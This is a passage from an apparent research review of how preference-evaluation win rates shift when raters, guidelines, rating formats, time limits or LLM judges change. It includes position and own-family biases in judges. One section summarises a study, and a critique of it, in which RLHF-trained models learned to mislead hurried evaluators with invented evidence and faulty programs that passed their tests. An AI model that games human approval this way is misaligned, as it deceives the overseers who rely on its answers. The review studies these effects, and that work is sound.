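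The general readers must have had different preferences from the other raters, even if weak ones, because careless choices alone could move the win rate from 27% toward 50% but not past it to 57%. They may also have chosen carelessly, since they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested a version of ChatGPT with extra training on each author's complete works. The trained readers now preferred the AI passages 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 30 points to 12. Subtracting the gap measured with the first models from the new model's win rate would therefore have overcorrected by about 18 points.

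Such a wide gap is probably unusual, because the trained readers had studied exactly the skill that the task required. Their training would matter less for an everyday email. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains conflicting verdicts on AI stories by estimating a separate set of weights for each reader, much like the weights on accuracy, length and style in the extended Bradley–Terry model. One of its two main groups, mostly lay readers, prioritizes accessible text and rich language.

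### Vendors and platforms

We found no published study in which two vendors judged the same pairs of model answers. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 24% of the HelpSteer2 dataset, whose raters came from Scale AI, and 39% of MultiPref, whose raters came from Prolific. However, the datasets also differ in their answers and rating scales, so the gap cannot be attributed to the vendors. The studies that gave different vendors the same material involved other kinds of labelling.

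The nearest equivalent to a preference judgment is a rating task at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. *Shop The Look* (Shiau, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds products resembling an object in a picture. Human raters judge how similar the products are, and Pinterest tried three sources of raters.

| Source of raters | Agreement among raters | Agreement with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
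| Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open crowdsourcing site | 47% | 32.5% |
| Hybrid, an outside platform with a fixed group of raters | 49% | 26.0% |
| In-house team | 95% | 89.5% |

The fixed group on Hybrid was slightly more consistent than the open crowd, but its ratings were further from the experts' ratings, so keeping the same people did not make the ratings more accurate. An on-site expert trained the in-house team and answered its questions. Part of that team's advantage may therefore come from having learned Pinterest's own idea of similarity, which an outside rater could reasonably disagree with.

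Pinterest also changed raters partway through a series of evaluations. Hybrid's raters assessed one version of the system, and the in-house team assessed the next two. Shiau and colleagues report that relevance improved by 24% between the first version and the second. If the in-house team judged only the later version, that gain includes the effect of changing raters. Relevance probably did improve, since clicks through to products rose by 29.2% in a live test, but this does not confirm that the gain was 24%.

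Professional labelling companies can also differ from one another. In *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024) gave two vendors the same 2,000 customer reviews and asked them to extract any product uses the customer mentioned. One vendor found a use in about 24% of the reviews and the other in about 18%, while the researchers found one in about 30%. The researchers had chosen both vendors based on past experience and reviews from the vendors' other customers. Models trained on the two vendors' labels scored 0.296 and 0.179 on a test where a model trained on the researchers' labels scored 0.598. The researchers also labelled the test, which may have favoured their own reading of the task.

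In the largest of these experiments, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), four annotation companies and workers on Mechanical Turk outlined instruments in the same surgical images. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk annotations were spam (deliberately poor work done for the payment), while the companies delivered none. If the same were true of preference ratings, and spammers chose at random, switching from Mechanical Turk to a company would increase the distance between every model's win rate and 50% by a quarter.

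The same group's earlier paper, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. The group estimated that a professional annotator's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker. Both papers involve 708 Mechanical Turk workers and images from the same kind of surgery, so they probably share data and should count as one piece of evidence.

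People can outline an instrument in a photograph correctly or incorrectly, but two careful raters may reasonably prefer different emails. These studies therefore support the idea that suppliers differ in carelessness and in how they interpret a task. They provide little evidence about whether one company's staff would prefer longer or friendlier answers than another's.

### Rankings by age, politics and gender

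Even raters from a single supplier can differ in ways that affect how models rank. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that a carefully composed sample matters.

Age affected model rankings the most. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared ties more often (12.5%, against 9.7% in the youngest group). If ties counted as losses, this difference alone would lower an average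 model's win rate by about 1.4 percentage points among older people.

However, the participants chose their own topics, so the age groups did not judge the same answers. Younger people may have asked for things that Magistral does well, in which case the ranking would change even if everyone had the same taste. Rank also exaggerates the differences between models in the lower part of the table, where many are statistically indistinguishable and a small change in rating can move a model past several others. The study is more relevant to public leaderboards, where voters also write the prompts, than to a developer who shows fixed answers to a new pool of raters.

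*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found smaller differences between men and women. DeepSeek Chat led among men and DeepSeek Reasoner among women, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in both groups. Its lead over GPT-4.5 was almost the same, at 0.06 on the Bradley–Terry scale among men and 0.07 among women. The ratings from non-binary participants were far more extreme, but they came from a sample of only 128, and the paper attributes the extremes to chance. A developer who divides a rating round into many small groups will find differences like these even if the groups don't really disagree.

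### New raters who reached similar conclusions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares two groups of raters who judged OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were trained on human preferences. The first group, about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI, had passed a screening test and supplied the training data. The second group, the "held-out" labellers, came from the same vendors but had not taken the test or produced any training data. They ranked the models much as the first group had and also strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 baselines. They agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the first group.

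The result is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people, but weaker evidence that win rates stay the same when the raters change. Both groups of raters came from the same vendors, and the gap between the models was large, with answers from the largest InstructGPT model beating those from GPT-3 85% of the time. A shift of two or three points, like those in MultiPref, would not change the ranking of models so far apart.

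OpenAI's second experiment gives a rough estimate of how much labellers' preferences differed. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the judgments of four groups at a time. The models predicted the judgments of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, so all but a small part of what they had learned applied to new people.

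*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preference judgments with detailed scoring, provides further evidence that individual raters have a limited effect. Outputs that were meant to be better won 66.9% of its comparisons, and this figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any one annotator was left out. But leaving out one annotator is a much smaller change than replacing the whole pool. The annotators also generally saw different versions of the outputs, so the experiment did not hold the answers fixed.

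Taken at face value, the shifts range from no more than 2.8 points on everyday tasks in MultiPref to about 30 points in literary fiction. A developer who replaces one general-purpose crowd with another may see a smaller shift than either, because researchers usually choose groups they expect to disagree. These experiments also don't measure how often a published trend includes a change of raters. Measuring that requires fixed models that people judge repeatedly over a long period. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena because many models there stay the same for months while the public that votes on them changes. But visitors also write new prompts, and the platform changes how often it selects each model, so a fixed model's win rate can change even if voters' standards don't.

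## Experiments that change the guidelines, the scale or the time allowed

A developer can also change the annotation protocol while keeping the same raters and answers. Experiments give fairly direct evidence about the effects of changing the question in the guidelines or the rating format. The evidence on time limits is less direct, because the main study of hurried raters used a single time limit for each task.

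### The stated purpose

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) hired seven professional proofreaders to rank news summaries written by GPT-4 and two smaller models, StableLM and FlanT5. The proofreaders ranked the summaries by overall preference and answered three narrower questions: which summary they would prefer if they were monitoring the news for important world events, which best captured the main details, and which had the fewest unnecessary details. The same people answered every question about the same summaries, so only the question changed.

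On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, StableLM beat FlanT5 54% of the time overall but 47% of the time for monitoring world events. Against GPT-4, StableLM won 21% of the time overall but 76% of the time on main details. GPT-4 beat FlanT5 on every question.

The reversal against FlanT5 may be due to chance, since these win rates come from 100 articles and three proofreaders. With one verdict per article, the margin of error around 54% is about 10 points either way, and even three independent verdicts per article would only reduce it to about 6. Shaib and colleagues argue that 50 articles are enough to identify the better model, because none of their 1,000 random samples of that size reversed an overall preference. That is surprising for a win rate of 54%, since chance should have put FlanT5 ahead in dozens of those samples.

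The jump from 21% to 76% is much too large to come from the choice of articles, but it is hard to interpret because the interface collected the rankings on one page and showed the article only on the next. The proofreaders had to decide which summary best captured the main details of an article they had not yet read. They could judge only how detailed each summary looked, which would favour a long summary or one with invented details. The result does show that three people can reverse a lopsided preference when the question changes, but it probably overstates the typical change because it is a dramatic example from the 27 comparisons the study made with a narrower question.

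### Rating answers singly or choosing between two

Raters can score each answer alone, with the higher score counted as a win, or they can see both answers and choose. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students use both methods on 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. In one task the students rated each answer from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose an answer or declared no preference. Each student did both tasks on the same material at different times and in a different order, and two students judged each pair.

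| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | One "no preference" | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same student, both formats | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two students, both rating singly | 54% | 32% | 14% |

When a student switched formats, the exact verdict changed about as often as when another student did the rating, but outright contradictions were less common. Some of the changes between formats are probably ordinary inconsistency. No student did the same task twice, so the study can't show how often students would have changed their minds in the same format.

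The format also affected which pairs produced strong disagreement. Only about a quarter of those that did in one format also did in the other. A developer who discards contentious comparisons would therefore keep a different set of prompts under each format, which could change the win rate again.

The first answer in each pair did slightly better in both formats, so most of the reversed verdicts seem to have cancelled out. However, "first" and "second" don't correspond to two models, and Dsouza and Kovatchev don't report how the format would affect a model's win rate.

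In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and improved its answers by generating 64 for each prompt and using a reward model to pick the best. They trained one reward model on choices between answers and another on ratings of individual answers. Human raters then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both formats.

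| How the reward model was trained | Gain over Alpaca-7B when raters choose | Gain when raters score singly |
|---|---|---|
| On choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| On single ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The version trained on choices gained 11.2 points when raters chose between answers and 4.3 when they scored each answer singly. It led its rival by 5.9 points in the first format and trailed by 0.7 in the second, a swing of 6.6 points. The test used 553 prompts. If the four win rates behind the swing were independent, its margin of error would be about 8 points. They share prompts and answers, so the real margin is probably smaller, but the result is still only suggestive.

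Bansal and colleagues also report that the two formats disagree on about 60% of comparisons, but in most of these disagreements one format gave a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of the study's 500 human comparisons, close to the 12% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. Why people contradict themselves is unclear. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* suggests that people give dense answers higher scores when rating them singly but care more about accuracy when choosing between two answers. In one of the paper's examples, however, the raters who chose between answers preferred the denser one, and those who scored answers singly penalised it.

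Researchers also disagree about which format is more reliable. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage when people chose between model answers.

### The tie option

Changing the format can also change the number of ties. Bansal's raters called 31% of the 500 pairs equal when they could choose "equal" directly, but gave both answers the same score in 41% of the pairs. If ties count as losses, the extra ties alone would lower the average win rate by about 5 points.

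Removing the tie option has a different effect, because raters who see no real difference must now pick a winner. Suppose they would have tied a fraction t of the comparisons, and they now give the model a share q of these. If a tie used to count as half a win, the win rate changes by

t × (q − ½)

With 30% ties, a model that receives two-thirds of the forced choices gains 5 points, and one that receives a third loses 5. An even split leaves the win rate unchanged, but the split may well be uneven, because length and formatting are easy to compare when two answers seem equally good. The change would therefore probably help models that write long, well-formatted answers.

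### Revised guidelines

A longer guideline does not necessarily change how people judge. In a 2022 experiment, Rädsch and colleagues tested three versions of the instructions for outlining instruments in surgical images: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and the longer text with pictures. The longer text made no significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that comprehensive text would improve their work. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five annotation suppliers, by between 14% and 52%, mostly on difficult images.

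These percentages are weak evidence about preference judgments, but the experiment suggests that the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much a revision matters. A few new worked examples could affect verdicts more than several pages of added explanation.

Developers might revise a preference guideline to discourage raters from rewarding length, or to make them check factual claims. Controlled tests of such revisions on fixed pairs of answers are hard to find, but we can use the weighted model to predict their effect if raters comply. The table uses the earlier example of a rater who can't check facts and gives length a weight of 0.5 and style a weight of 0.4. One answer is less accurate than the reference but longer and better in style, and the other differs from the reference by the same amounts in the opposite directions. Ignoring length reduces the length weight to zero,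 and checking claims raises the accuracy weight from zero to 1.

| Guideline | Longer, less accurate answer wins | Shorter, more accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 33% |
| Ignore length | 55% | 45% |
| Check claims | 43% | 57% |
| Both | 31% | 69% |

Either instruction moves the two win rates in opposite directions. Telling raters to penalise length, rather than ignore it, would make the weight on length negative and the effect larger.

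The instruction about length is also easier to follow than the one about accuracy. Raters can see which answer is longer, but to check a claim they need knowledge or a source, and enough time to use it. The earlier finding that separate accuracy questions did not help crowd workers suggests that asking raters to judge accuracy without giving them these may change their verdicts little.

### Time to read and sources to consult

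In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. When they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked, they took only 9% longer (455 seconds). Most of the time evidently went into reading and thinking, and a three-minute limit on the same task would remove more than half of that time.

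A time limit probably affects some parts of the judgment more than others. Raters notice length, layout and tone while they read, or before. They usually check claims afterwards, by working through a calculation or searching for a source, so checking is the first thing they drop when time runs out. In the weighted model, the weight on accuracy falls while the weights on length and style stay the same or grow. This change can turn a losing model into a winning one, which random verdicts cannot do.

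Research outside preference evaluation supports parts of this account. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than those who had to answer within 4 seconds. The time available affected which criterion people applied, not only how accurately they applied it.

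*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) is a closer parallel. It gave some participants enough time and others too little, and those with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. The effect was clear but modest. The reported statistics imply that time explained about 6% of the variation in overall evaluation scores that other factors left unexplained, and about 3% for trustworthiness.

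Some raters work quickly by choice rather than because of a time limit. The seven raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* compared pairs of stories of about 450 words each, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest rater must have read at least 500 words a minute, roughly twice a normal reading speed, while also rating the stories on six qualities. Yet a later version of the paper reports that leaving out a single slower rater could move the win rate by as much as 4.1 points, and leaving out a fast one had a similar effect. With only seven raters, differences in taste could hide any effect of speed. Someone who habitually reads fast may also judge differently from a slow reader who has to hurry.

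A fixed limit is also stricter for long answers, because raters have less time for each claim. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) asked people whether answers of different lengths were correct, and found that they generally agreed with the model. But longer answers also took longer to read, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. It therefore does not show whether a short limit could raise a model's win rate just because its answers are too long to check.

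Access to sources and tools matters most when an answer can be objectively right or wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on reward models, relabelled a set of verified preferences by several methods. People working without language-model tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. Language models labelling under human guidance matched 87% and 77%, and a version that also retrieved similar examples matched 93% and 84%. The verified labels came from the same project, so they may favour its own methods. The first two methods differ in who does the labelling as well as in the tools used, so the six-point gap between them on objective comparisons is only a rough guide to what fact-checking tools contribute.

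Tools and sources don't always improve checking. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, people with sufficient time and continuous access to a language model scored 34.0% on evaluating trustworthiness, against 44.3% for people without one. According to the paper, differences related to access were small and should be interpreted cautiously. Shaib's proofreaders eventually saw the full article and marked factual errors in the summaries. Agreement between pairs of proofreaders ranged from 0.13 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have differed in how much vague wording they tolerated, or found the checking too demanding.

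### Hurried raters and persuasive errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how people with limited time judge answers that may be wrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score well on a reward meant to imitate human approval. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

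In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They were given the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. The passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take around 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

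| Task | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more answers mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They did not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes for both models in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs often passed every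 test the students wrote.

The study measured approval of single answers rather than a win rate, though a rater who believes a wrong answer will often prefer it to a correct but less convincing one. Because the time limits never changed, the results do not show how much of the rise in approval would have disappeared with more time. Wen and colleagues recommend further work with both more and less capable evaluators.

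*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes part of the study. The critics found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. Training could therefore reward a convincing argument but was unlikely to reward a correct answer. When the critics fixed these problems for the general reward model and used a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They found smaller truncation problems in the programming task but did not rerun it.

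The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large. But they didn't repeat the human study, so the critique doesn't overturn its results for the models that Wen and colleagues tested. The training, whatever its flaws, produced models whose errors evaluators accepted more often within the same time. How often developers create such models by accident remains uncertain.

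Other recent work suggests that persuasive errors don't usually dominate a ranking. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, turned five benchmarks with known answers into head-to-head contests judged by language models. On four of them, the rankings differed from the accuracy rankings on only 6–9% of model pairs, but on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, they differed on 20%. The judges did not have the correct answers but were asked to choose the answer more likely to be correct. The result is therefore more reassuring about contests with that instruction than about hurried people who only say which answer they like better.

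A worked example shows how a time limit could still affect a particular model. Suppose the reference model makes no errors, and two new models each have a serious error in 30% of their answers. A rater who notices an error always prefers the reference. Otherwise, the new model's style wins 60% of the time. If c is the share of errors that raters notice, the win rate is

0.6 × (1 − 0.3c)

Model P makes persuasive errors, so raters notice 20% of them in two minutes and 80% in ten. Model Q's errors are obvious, and raters notice 80% in two minutes and 90% in ten.

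| Time limit | Model P, persuasive errors | Model Q, obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| Ten minutes | 45.6% | 43.8% |

Shortening the time limit from ten minutes to two raises P's win rate by 10.8 points, from 45.6% to 56.4%, and Q's by only 1.8 points. P then appears to beat the reference, although its answers are the same. Returning to ten minutes lowers P's win rate again, with no decline in the model. If the reference also made persuasive errors, the effect would be smaller, because raters with more time would catch those errors too.

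### When the new protocol is better

A developer may have changed the guideline because the old one produced poor judgments. Raters who have ten minutes and access to sources will probably reward accuracy more reliably than raters who have two minutes and no sources, and a developer that sells a tool for medical or legal work should want the slower judgments. The better choice is less obvious for casual chat. Users skim too, so quick judgments may predict their preferences better than judgments made after an hour of fact-checking.

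Even a clear improvement in the protocol changes what the win rate measures. Suppose the developer of model P gives its raters ten minutes instead of two and, at the same time, releases a version with serious errors in 15% of answers instead of 30%. The new version wins 52.8% of comparisons under the new limit, while the old version won 56.4% under the old limit. The published win rate falls by 3.6 points, although the developer has halved the rate of serious errors and improved its evaluation. If raters had been given ten minutes in both rounds, the win rate would have risen by 7.2 points. With two minutes in both, it would have risen by 1.8.

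## Experiments that replace human raters or change the LLM judge

Developers can also replace human raters with an LLM judge, or one judge with another. They usually justify the first change with an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which the judge and people prefer the same answer. But the win rate can still change when agreement is high, because the judge may favour the same model in all the remaining disagreements.

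### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

Suppose that a judge agrees with human raters on 80% of comparisons and nobody declares a tie. Let a be the agreement rate, and let g be the share of disagreements in which the judge prefers the model and the raters prefer its opponent. Replacing the raters with the judge changes the model's win rate by

(1 − a) × (2g − 1)

| Share of disagreements that favour the model | Change in win rate | Win rate with the judge, if raters gave 50% |
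|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| 65% | +6 points | 56% |
| 100% | +20 points | 70% |

An agreement rate of 80% therefore still allows the win rate to change by up to 20 points in either direction. Low agreement can also leave win rates almost unchanged. In MultiPref, experts and crowd workers often picked opposite winners, yet no model's win rate moved by more than 2.8 points.

Gao and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on individual comparisons does not always match its usefulness for ranking models. AlpacaEval's reported correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98, according to Xu and colleagues, but such figures come from models of very different strengths. Among models less than two points apart, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena fell from 0.77 to 0.21 for Arena-Hard and from 0.87 to 0.08 for MixEval-Hard, two other automatic tests. Part of this decline is unavoidable,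 because human votes also rank nearly equal models unreliably.

### Judges that agree more with crowd workers

The choice of human raters also affects the agreement rate. Jha ran three open-weight judges on 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each. The judges used the same five-point scale as the human raters and saw every pair in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

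| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Gap | Verdicts reversed by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Jha had chosen a different main method in advance, which averages the two orders and keeps all the comparisons. With that method, the gaps are 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the confidence interval reaches zero for two of the judges. An earlier run of Qwen3.6-27B on half as many comparisons was also inconclusive.

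Jha first attributed the gap to noise in the judges' verdicts. If that were right, the gap should have been larger for more consistent judges, but it was smaller, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Another possible explanation is that developers train open-weight models largely on preferences from paid crowd workers, but Jha had no training data records to test this.

A developer who replaces experts with one of these judges may therefore get verdicts closer to a crowd's. Jha does not report the models' win rates under each judge, so the gap doesn't show which models would benefit.

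### The order of the answers and the output format

The reversal rates in the table are larger than the gaps between experts and crowd workers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found even higher rates among older open-weight models. Their four judges reversed 55.4% of verdicts when the answers swapped positions, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%.

Random errors alone can't explain a reversal rate above 50%. If a judge chooses its favoured answer with probability p, independently each time and whatever the order, the chance that its two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The order of the answers must therefore have influenced Gemma 2's verdicts. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time would produce the same reversal rate.

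Showing every pair in both orders and counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the advantage of coming first, but it also pulls the win rate towards 50%, as careless human verdicts do. Suppose that a model wins 70% of the comparisons on which a judge is consistent. Its overall win rate would be 54.2% with Gemma 2's rate of reversals and 61.6% with the 42.1% rate that Awuni and colleagues measured for Qwen 2.5. Switching from Gemma 2 to Qwen 2.5 could therefore add about seven points even if both judges favoured the model equally often when consistent.

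Changing the format of the judge's reply can have a larger effect. Jha asked one judge for its verdicts on the same 500 comparisons twice, once inside a short structured record and once as a single character. The model, prompt and random seed stayed the same, but the two sets of verdicts matched on only 47.2% of comparisons. The judge switched from answer A to answer B 146 times and from B to A only three times. If a developer always listed its own model as answer A, these reversals alone would lower its win rate by almost 29 points. Shuffling the answer order would prevent most of this loss, but it would not restore the original verdicts.

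Jha traced most of the difference to the text surrounding the verdict. When the software supplied the opening of the structured record and read off the judge's next choice, agreement with the original verdicts rose to 94.6%. A small software change can therefore break a win-rate trend, even though a developer might not think of it as a change of judge.

### Longer answers and answers from the same family

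Earlier studies found that LLM judges generally favoured longer answers, but more recent results vary by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer contained extra material. Judges from Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families favoured the longer answer, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. A Claude judge slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). All of these judges preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

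Changing judges can change the win rate even when the answers stay the same. In the weighted model, an answer one unit longer than its opponent and otherwise equal wins 57.4% of the time if the judge's weight on length is 0.3, but 47.5% if a new judge's weight is −0.1.

However, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, with scores below 0.011. It used a single set of instructions on one benchmark, MT-Bench, and warns against assuming that the result holds elsewhere. Padding an answer may also affect judges more than the ordinary differences in length between models do. A developer would have to test its own judge on its own prompts to know which result applies.

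A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. This bias is hard to measure because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality. Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges preferred the same family's answers. Each judge assessed answers from another model in its family, but none assessed its own output.

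| Family that wrote the answers | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge, by an average of 6.7 points. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have been misleading. Qwen would look heavily biased because it wrote the strongest answers, and Yi would look unbiased because it wrote the weakest. Adding blind human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the own-family advantage.

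Familiarity may explain part of the LLM judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This doesn't show that predictability caused the preference, since something else could make the answers both more predictable and more likely to be preferred.

Other studies find that the effect varies between judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), some judges underrated their own answers by as much as 38% relative to other judges, while others overrated theirs by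 up to 90%. Applying the same deduction for family bias to every judge would therefore correct some win rates and distort others.

Style and family preferences may matter less for rankings. When Remeli and Hardt adjusted their rankings for both, agreement with accuracy improved only slightly. They note that such biases could still affect absolute numbers, and a win rate against a fixed reference model is an absolute number.

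### Raters who secretly use chatbots

A developer may also have an LLM judge without knowing it, because paid raters can ask a chatbot to do their work. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers produced by language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, which may mean that the others missed some cases. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI on parts of the survey.

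These figures come from writing tasks and may not apply to preference judgments. Copying two long answers into a chatbot is easier than reading them carefully but harder than clicking at random, so raters could be more or less tempted to do it than writers. It is probably also harder to detect. The researchers who noticed chatbot use most often mentioned an artificial writing style and unusually fast work, but a preference vote contains no writing, and a rater can wait before clicking.

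Suppose that human raters pick a model over the reference model 52% of the time and a chatbot picks it 60% of the time. If the chatbot's share of verdicts rises from 10% to 35% between two rounds, the formula for a changing mix of raters gives a 2-point rise in the win rate. The win rate could fall instead if the chatbot tends to pick responses from its own model family and the reference model belongs to that family.

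Ordinary quality checks may not reveal that raters are relying on chatbots. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) asked people and language models to classify texts. The models agreed with the study's main human annotators about as well as those annotators agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the main annotators less. If preference judgments follow the same pattern, a rater who relies on a chatbot could look more competent than an honest one. Raters who use the same chatbot would also tend to agree with one another, so a developer might take rising agreement as a sign of better work.

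### An audit of judge upgrades on pairs of answers

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the effect of replacing an LLM judge with a larger or newer model. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Three of the four datasets consisted of pairs of answers with known human preferences or correct verdicts.

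Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, and also rose on votes from Chatbot Arena. But on PandaLM, which covers a broad range of tasks, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest. From one MiniMax release to the next, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

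Yang and colleagues report accuracy, not win rates, and accuracy, like an agreement rate, does not determine the win rate. At the extreme, two judges that each match human raters on 80% of comparisons could give the same model win rates of 70% and 30%. The stable accuracy of the MiniMax judges therefore does not show that their win rates would also have been stable.

The audit shows that some biases change with the judge. The smallest Qwen3 model reversed 32.0% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers changed places, compared with 11.7–14.7% for the MiniMax releases. The measured bias towards padded answers fell from 54.7% to about 13%. A developer who made such a switch should expect wordy models to lose some of their advantage, even if their answers stayed the same.

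Taking several votes from one LLM judge does not necessarily make it much more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model judged 46.3% of LLMBar pairs correctly with one vote per pair, 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five. The extra votes added little because the model mostly repeated its mistakes. Combining judges from different model families may dilute each family's preferences, but the results still depend on which families are included. Awuni and colleagues found that removing one family from a balanced panel of four changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

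Software that reads the verdicts can also favour one side. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. If the software could not read a judge's first reply, it counted it as a vote for answer A. They did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the resulting change came from the debate. The same problem could arise in an ordinary evaluation if a new judge writes its verdicts in a format the old software can't read.

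### Three upgrades tested on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang (2026) examined upgrades within a model family more closely in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They collected a fixed set of 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Old and new versions of three open-weight judges then scored proposals from this set with the same instructions and settings. Zhang and Yang recorded their main tests before seeing the scores.

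The detailed test used 48 proposals, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed, and the results were checked on a larger set. Changes were measured in standard deviations, the typical distance between a proposal's score and the average.

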